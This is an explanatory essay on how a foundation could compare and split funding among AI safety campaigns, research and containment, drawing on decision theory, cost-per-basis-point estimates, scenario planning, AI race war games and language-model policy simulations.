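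He concedes that he can't prove that a rational person's probabilities must be this imprecise, and he relies partly on intuition. Imprecision also has a drawback, which he illustrates with two bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while the other does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But someone who considers every probability from 20 to 80 percent reasonable may turn down each bet in turn, since each loses money on average at some probabilities in that range.

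A more cautious rule avoids this because it judges each option by its lowest expected value. Someone following it would choose the small grant in the table. Mogensen thinks this rule is too pessimistic because it requires people to act as though the worst estimate for each option were correct.

### Effects nobody has thought of

The table assumes that the analyst knows the possible outcomes. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we often don't know them. Some possible futures have never occurred to us. We can imagine others only in outline. "AI takes over", for example, covers futures of very different value. Somebody assessing human feedback research in 2015 would probably not have listed a race between chatbot companies among its effects.

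DiGiovanni proposes evaluating each option under every reasonable way of filling in the missing details. If neither option is better under all of them, we have no grounds for ranking the two. He thinks people who try to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and for all time, are in this situation whichever options they compare. They have repeatedly discovered considerations that turned an apparently good action into a bad one, so they should expect to find more.

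DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that not knowing whether an intervention's unknown effects are good or bad overall is no reason to assume they cancel out exactly. If we discover one of these effects, that should also change what we expect of those still undiscovered, so we could no longer expect them to cancel out.

His conclusion doesn't mean that nothing matters, because someone can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate that don't depend on adding up all the consequences. The conclusion is also less of a problem for a foundation that cares only about people now alive, since far fewer effects are relevant to its choice.

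### Choosing anyway

The foundation still has to do something with its $10 million, so it could settle on the probabilities that seem best and act on them. Greaves allows that this may be the right response. DiGiovanni attributes to Gregory Lewis the further argument that our intuitions about which action is better need only be slightly more reliable than chance. DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence of such reliability for an action's total consequences, and that being forced to choose doesn't give us a reason to think our choice is better. Acting on a best guess also leaves open what to do when guesses differ. An analyst who puts the project's chance of success at 55 percent will reject it, and one who puts it at 60 percent will accept it, although both have the same evidence and neither has made a reasoning error.

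A funder could instead set aside the effects that nobody can assess and decide by the rest, which will mostly be in the near future. DiGiovanni calls this bracketing and thinks it arguably favours causes that help people soon. It works well for bed nets, because researchers have good data on how many cases of malaria they prevent. It is less useful for AI safety. A research grant could speed up AI development well within ten years, so the foundation has to judge whether it will, even if it looks only that far ahead. Bracketing also leaves open why the predictable effects should decide the choice when the ones set aside may be much larger.

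The foundation could also choose options that are easy to undo, such as a one-year grant or a limit on AI that expires unless legislators renew it. Suppose it could stop the risky project after half the damage was done, so that failure did 2 units of harm instead of 4. The expected value would rise from 0.2 to 1.0, and it would stay positive as long as the chance of success was above 40 percent. DiGiovanni mentions the similar idea of saving resources until the situation is clearer.

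But stopping early helps only if someone notices the harm in time, and nobody is likely to notice that a grant has made dangerous AI arrive a day sooner. Some harm is also permanent, because companies can keep using a method after the foundation stops paying the researchers who published it. Saving the money may be irreversible too, if dangerous AI arrives before the foundation has spent it.

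## How can the three be compared and a budget divided among them?

Campaigns, research and containment are measured in different units, and nobody can convert one into another. A million dollars buys around 200 million quality-adjusted viewer minutes from a good video channel or 140 quality-adjusted research years from a student group, while estimates for containment come in basis points. The first two purchases are equally good if a research year is worth about 1.4 million viewer minutes, or 24,000 hours. Nobody has measured whether it is worth more or less, so two donors who accept both estimates can still disagree about which purchase is better.

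NunoSempere faced this problem when SoGive, a charity evaluator, commissioned him to find a funding threshold for work on existential risk. He considered ten methods.

| Method | Feasible? | Recommended? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Impossible | No | They would need many copies of the world |
| Shapley values | Even more impossible | No | They would need still more copies |
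| Natural experiments | Unlikely | No | Most interventions offer too few cases |
| Direct estimates of risk reduction | With effort | Maybe | Even the analyst may not trust the result |
| Asking people how much they value one project relative to another | Yes | Maybe | It takes a long time, and the reasons stay hidden |
| Counting intermediate outputs, such as papers | Yes | Yes | Different outputs need an exchange rate |
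| Thresholds and sanity checks | Yes | Yes | Someone has to set the threshold |
| Using other funders as a benchmark | Yes | Not really | Their beliefs and constraints may differ |
| Expert intuition | Yes | In moderation | It depends on a few people's judgement |
| Scoring projects on a checklist | Yes | No | Twice the score doesn't mean twice the value |

He recommends only two methods without reservation. Counting intermediate outputs still requires the missing exchange rate, because someone has to decide how many papers equal one meeting with a legislator. With a threshold, the foundation only needs to know whether a project is clearly good enough or clearly not, which takes less information than working out exactly what it achieves.

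### What should a basis point cost?

NunoSempere's most ambitious threshold is about $5.4 million per basis point of existential risk removed. He reasons that it would be a good outcome if funders of existential risk work spent all their money and the risk fell to zero. He estimates that they have $3 billion to $15 billion and that the risk is 7 to 30 percent, then divides the money by the risk. Funders should eagerly pay for anything cheaper than this threshold. The threshold rises with the money available, and he wrote the analysis years before he posted it in July 2026. If a tenth of the $112 billion that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to charity went to this work, the threshold would roughly double.

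At the other extreme, he would reject anything that costs more than about $3 billion per basis point. He gets this figure by imagining the largest effort humanity could plausibly make, in which 10 to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year and bring the risk down from 100 percent to zero. At a higher price per basis point, even an effort that large couldn't eliminate the risk.

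Between these limits, he uses technical AI safety research as a benchmark, since a funder could usually pay for that instead. He guesses that the field has lowered the risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, with 300 to 10,000 people who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years. The resulting estimate is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, a range so wide that few projects clearly beat it. SoGive's editors suspected that several inputs were off. The calculation also leaves out any harm the field has done, although NunoSempere points out that the rationality community, which was concerned about AI risk early on, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

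Averaging a range of prices like this can badly mislead a funder, because expected value depends on the average number of basis points removed per dollar, not on the average price per basis point. Suppose, using invented figures, that removing a basis point is equally likely to cost $1 million or $1 billion. The average price is about $500 million, but a million dollars removes half a basis point on average, an effective price of $2 million. In NunoSempere's simulation of safety research, the average price is $94 billion per basis point, because in some draws the research achieves almost nothing. The average benefit is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, an effective price of $7.4 million. On his inputs, the foundation's $10 million would remove about 1.4 basis points.

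He also collected prices from other people. Several of them had answered a question on the Effective Altruism Forum about what a 0.01 percent chance of existential catastrophe was worth in 2021 dollars. The table lists these prices beside his thresholds.

| Price per basis point | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $5.4 million | NunoSempere's threshold for funding eagerly |
| $27 million | His median for technical AI safety research |
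| $100 million to $1 billion | The forum user Linch, from a gut feeling about the available grants |
| $3 billion | NunoSempere's threshold for rejecting a project |
| $3.5 billion | The forum user Khorton, from the cost of saving people now alive |
| $20 billion | A figure attributed to Open Philanthropy |
| More than $70 billion | NunoSempere's own earlier answer |

The highest price is about 13,000 times the lowest, partly because these people were answering different questions. The prices from $3.5 billion upwards are ones at which reducing existential risk would still beat ordinary charity, while the two lowest are estimates of what a funder might actually have to pay. The prices also aren't all independent, because another forum user, Thomas Kwa, derived a set of estimates by working backwards from Linch's gut feeling.

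Small errors can also change cost estimates substantially. By default, a model from the research group Rethink Priorities assumes that $8 billion to $20 billion buys a 0.6 percent reduction in existential risk. NunoSempere converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But if the reduction is absolute, it equals 60 basis points, and the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

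A donor choosing between causes can also calculate a price of this kind. If a health charity saves a life for $5,000, removing one basis point of risk is worth $4 billion, counting only people now alive. To be ten times as good as the charity, a project has to remove a basis point for $400 million. Counting the next few generations as well raises that limit to about $670 million, or about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars.

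Some earlier estimates are easy to judge against these thresholds. Under the doubling rule, research costs about $40 million per basis point at a 10 percent risk, which is too much to fund eagerly but far below the level for rejection. The first basis point on Jones's curve costs almost $900 billion, 300 times NunoSempere's limit. But the foundation can't use a threshold to determine which of these two assumptions about research is right.

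### Projects that change each other's value

A price per basis point also treats a project as though its effect didn't depend on what else receives funding. In an invented example, researchers have a 4 percent chance each year of solving the safety problem, and dangerous AI arrives in five years. The chance that they solve it in time is

1 − 0.96<sup>5</sup> = 18.5 percent.

A research programme could double the yearly chance to 8 percent, and a slowdown could double the time to ten years.

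| Yearly chance of a solution | Solved within five years | Solved within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 18.5% | 33.5% |
| 8 percent | 34.1% | 56.6% |

Faster research alone gains 15.6 percentage points, and extra time alone gains about 15. Together they gain 38 points, well above the 31-point sum of their separate gains.

Suppose a campaign raises the chance of the slowdown by 5 percentage points. If research stays slow, the campaign adds 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points to the chance of a solution. If research speeds up, it adds 0.05 × 22.5 = 1.1 points. An analyst who studied the campaign in isolation would undervalue it by a third if another funder were already paying for faster research, so the foundation needs to know what other funders are doing before it can rank its own options.

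Extra time doesn't always become more valuable as research improves. Let *s* be the chance that researchers fail in the first five years. Another five years help only if they fail in the first period and succeed in the second, so the extra time adds

*s* × (1 − *s*)

which is largest when *s* is one half. In the example, faster research lowers *s* from 82 to 66 percent, closer to a half, so time gains value. If researchers had a 40 percent chance every year, they would probably succeed within five years anyway, and the extra time would add only 7 points. Doubling their yearly chance to 80 percent would make it nearly worthless. A funder who thinks the safety problem is hard has a reason to pay for research and delay together, while one who thinks it is easy can treat them as substitutes.

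All of this assumes that safety researchers keep working at full speed during the slowdown and that developers adopt what they find.

### Why is there no GiveWell for AI safety?

Donors have asked for GiveWell-style comparisons of AI safety groups. People in the field who discussed the idea in 2025 agreed that nobody could estimate a group's effect on extinction risk with anything like GiveWell's rigour. An analyst would have to make up some inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically change the results.

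The field also changes too fast for slow, careful studies. One study that GiveWell relies on took about eight years from start to publication, and ChatGPT has existed for less than four. A line of research can go out of fashion in that time, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its influence after an election.

Social obstacles also help explain why few estimates are public. Not many people are good at this kind of analysis, and in a small field, criticising an organisation often means criticising acquaintances. Large funders make estimates for their own use but gain little by publishing them. These obstacles don't imply that estimates are useless, and some of those involved wanted the field to make more of them.

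The most constructive suggestion was to state a worldview first and then estimate each project's effect assuming that worldview is correct. For example, an analyst might estimate how much another million dollars for a certain group would lower the risk if safety methods carry over from current models to much stronger ones. The estimate is useful for ranking projects only to readers who accept that assumption. The foundation still has to decide how much of its budget to allocate according to each worldview.

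### Five ways to spend the same money

Suppose the foundation takes three worldviews seriously. In the first, safety methods developed on current models also work on stronger ones. In the second, they don't, and only limits on what developers build can help. In the third, limits backfire because they let less careful developers take the lead. The next table gives invented probabilities for the worldviews and the number of basis points that $10 million removes under each. For simplicity, the example assumes that half the money always has half the effect.

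| Option | Methods carry over (40%) | Only limits help (40%) | Limits backfire (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness-raising | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Research | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Containment | 1 | 8 | −3 | 3.0 |

Containment has the highest expected value, so a funder who maximises expected value spends the whole budget on it. That choice is fairly fragile, because research would come first if the chance that only limits help fell below 29 percent and the other two worldviews stayed in the same proportion. Funders who distrust their probabilities that much have proposed other rules, which lead to different allocations.

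| Rule | Grant | Methods carry over | Only limits help | Limits backfire | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | $10 million for containment | 1 | 8 | −3 | 3.0 |
| Divide the money among worldviews | $6 million for research, $4 million for containment | 2.8 | 3.2 | −0.6 | 2.3 |
| Best worst case | $6 million for research, $4 million for awareness-raising | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
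| Pay in stages | $2 million for containment, then $8 million for containment or research | 1 | 8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Prefer what can be undone | $10 million for limits that expire | 1 | 6 | −1 | 2.6 |

### Dividing the money among worldviews

Worldview diversification divides the budget among worldviews and spends each share on the intervention that is best under that worldview. Here each worldview's share equals its probability. Research gets 60 percent of the budget, 40 from "methods carry over" and 20 from "limits backfire", and containment gets the other 40 percent. Awareness-raising gets nothing, because it isn't the best option under any of the worldviews.

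This lowers expected value by 0.7 basis points, and the grants can have opposite effects. If limits backfire, the $4 million for containment adds 1.2 basis points of risk, while the $6 million for research removes only 0.6.

The rule is most attractive when worldviews differ about values as well as facts. Suppose the foundation gives a 1 percent chance to the view that 10<sup>16</sup> future lives count as much as present ones, and 99 percent to the view that only the eight billion people now alive count. If it weights the lives each view counts by that view's probability and adds the results, the future lives outweigh the present ones by more than 12,000 to one, and a view it considers very unlikely determines how the whole budget is spent. Dividing the budget in proportion to probability gives that view 1 percent of the money. However, expected value theory does not imply that a worldview's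 share should equal its probability, so funders have to defend this convention on other grounds, such as fairness between the views.

Diminishing returns can also give a foundation reason to split its money, even if it only wants to maximise expected value. If the first $5 million for containment achieved 2.4 of the 3 basis points, and the first $5 million for research achieved 1.2 of its 1.8, then giving half to each would remove 3.6 basis points in expectation, compared with 3 for containment alone.

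### Doing tolerably well in every scenario

A more cautious funder can choose the grant with the best worst case. Research alone achieves nothing if only limits help, and awareness-raising alone removes as little as 0.5 basis points of risk. A mixture of the two removes at least 0.8 basis points under every worldview, more than any single option guarantees, but its expected value is only slightly more than half that of containment.

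This rule doesn't use the probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which scenarios are listed, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If the foundation crossed out "limits backfire", the best worst case would come from spending $6.4 million on research, $3.6 million on containment and nothing on awareness-raising.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends scenario planning for AI strategy because neither experts nor forecasters have predicted AI reliably. The forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in its 2019 tournament on AI progress. A scenario planner picks a few important uncertainties, gives each a few possible values, and tests a strategy against the combinations. For example, three dates for the arrival of human-level AI and three levels of alignment difficulty make nine scenarios, few enough for a person to think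 through one by one.

The number of scenarios quickly becomes too large to examine each one. When Hua and Belfield studied how well European competition law would work as AI develops, they had 486 combinations, so they examined nearly every uncertainty separately. Convergence Analysis warns that this can miss effects that appear only in combination. For instance, people might generally prefer advanced AI to arrive later, but prefer it sooner if alignment turned out to be easy. Kilian and colleagues had more than 15 million combinations and used a computer to reduce them to four typical scenarios. They based the selection on expert forecasts, so the method still relied on the forecasts that scenario planning was supposed to supplement.

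Convergence Analysis also accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners will then have to judge which scenarios are more likely. Scenario planning therefore postpones and narrows the question of probability but can't remove it. It can also help the foundation find projects that are useful in every scenario. One example from Anthropic's published plans is research on measuring how safe a system is, which can demonstrate that systems are safe if alignment is easy and convince people to stop building them if it is impossible. In robust decision-making, a related method, planners search for the conditions under which a plan fails and then look for changes that would prevent the failure.

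### Paying in stages

In the staged plan, the foundation spends $2 million on containment work and waits a year before committing the remaining $8 million. It writes down in advance what evidence would make it stop funding containment, such as signs that rivals are speeding up while careful developers hold back. If that evidence appears, the $8 million goes to research. If a year is enough to tell reliably whether limits backfire, the expected value rises from 3.0 to 3.6 basis points.

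However, waiting can make the second payment less effective. If a year's delay reduces its effectiveness by more than about 21 percent, the foundation should pay everything at once. The Center for AI Safety discounts research by 20 percent a year, and a loss of that size here would cancel nearly all of the gain from waiting. False alarms also lower the expected value, by about a quarter of a basis point if the stopping condition is met by mistake in a tenth of the cases where only limits help.

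Staged funding is consistent with maximising expected value, since a funder with that goal would also want to learn before spending. The foundation gives up speed and the trust of people who need longer contracts. A good researcher, for example, may not leave a secure job for a grant that could end in twelve months.

Stopping conditions are easiest to write for steps people can measure. The foundation could end a campaign if a randomised survey showed no change in opinion after a month, and end a research grant if a method failed on the next generation of models. Writing the conditions early prevents the foundation from deciding afterwards that whatever happened was a success.

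### Steps that can be undone

In the last row of the table, the limits expire unless legislators renew them. If only limits help, this lowers the benefit from 8 to 6 basis points, because the law might lapse when people need it. If limits backfire, it reduces the harm from 3 to 1. Both changes are 2 basis points, so the expiry date improves the expected value only if limits are more likely to backfire than to be the only thing that helps. With the probabilities used here, the expiry date lowers the expected value by 0.4 basis points.

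The other options are harder to reverse, because people keep the beliefs a campaign gave them and companies keep the methods researchers publish. A funder who strongly prefers reversible steps may therefore favour spending on limits over ideas, even though limits look more drastic.

### What can war games add?

People can't rerun the arrival of advanced AI, but they can simulate it in games such as Intelligence Rising, where two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies. On each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

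No team delayed the release of the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game, and many players already knew the arguments for caution. Pausing earlier, before AI reached human-level generality, frequently led to better outcomes. If real leaders behave like the players, the foundation should fund agreements that take effect early rather than rely on restraint at the last moment.

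The games also give a reason to spend on security. Teams stole AI models or research secrets in many games, and some players learned only near the end that rivals had stolen the work they had spent the whole game on. The results are less encouraging for campaigns. In almost every game someone advocated for AI safety, which often helped but didn't guarantee a good ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that information and lobbying won't change how companies and governments act unless their incentives also change.

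A funder should trust the players' choices more than the outcomes that followed. A team that refuses to wait has made a real decision, though for imaginary stakes, whereas the facilitator's judgement, the rules and the dice determine whether a pause prevents a catastrophe. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI is common.

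In September 2026, OpenAI gave up a planned release after its own safety tests, which is more caution than any team in the game showed with its final system. The comparison is only partial, because OpenAI's model was far weaker than the AI at the end of the game, and a company loses less by waiting when it doesn't believe that the next release will decide everything.

Organisers could make the games more like experiments, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether the governments begin with an inspection agreement, then comparing how often the players keep to a pause. With about 20 games of each kind, they could reliably detect a rise from 50 to 90 percent, but they would need almost 390 of each to detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent.

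### Simulated policy trials

Computers can repeat a simulation far more often than people can play a game. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tested policies against three harms that generative AI might do through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. They started with short stories, written by a language model, that describe each harm in the United States about five years in the future. Members of the public had read such stories and suggested remedies. The 31 remedies for political manipulation alone can be combined into more than two billion packages.

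For each package they tried, a language model rewrote the stories as though the measures were in force. Another model, adjusted to match ratings by ordinary people, then scored how severe the harm was and how many people it affected, before and after. The score of a package was

*α* × (harm reduced) − *β* × (cost) + *γ* × (public support)

where the user chooses the three weights. A genetic algorithm searched for good packages by combining parts of high-scoring ones, making occasional random changes and repeating the process.

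The best packages depended heavily on the weights. They contained only one or two measures when all three weights were equal, and between 7 and 15 when only harm counted. In runs that ignored cost, two thirds of the packages included at least one measure that the expert panel considered legally or technically impossible. A funder could use this method to show colleagues how much of their disagreement comes from different values and how much from different predictions.

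The estimates of harm deserve much less trust. Packages of one or two measures lowered severity by 1.28 points on a five-point scale, while packages averaging 11 measures lowered it by 1.76. For political manipulation, the small package was a single rule that technology companies should be transparent about the data they collect and use. This rule seems unlikely to achieve most of what a long list of laws could. The model may write a happier story whenever its instructions mention a new policy, whatever the policy is, and researchers could check this by giving it an irrelevant one.

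Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived harm, not actual harm. The people whose ratings guided the model agreed with one another very little, with an average reliability of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate test, the model's scores followed the average human ratings fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.79 for severity. But those ratings are readers' opinions of stories about a law, which are weak evidence of what the law would do.

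One run cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days, so the foundation could afford thousands. Repetition would reduce the random variation between runs, but not the errors caused by using the same language model in every run. Barnett and colleagues present the method as a cheap way to choose which policies deserve a proper trial. Researchers can run such trials for many media policies, for example by putting warning labels on some articles and not on others. They can't run one for a treaty against dangerous AI, so if a simulation ranked the treaty first, the foundation would have another estimate to check by argument.
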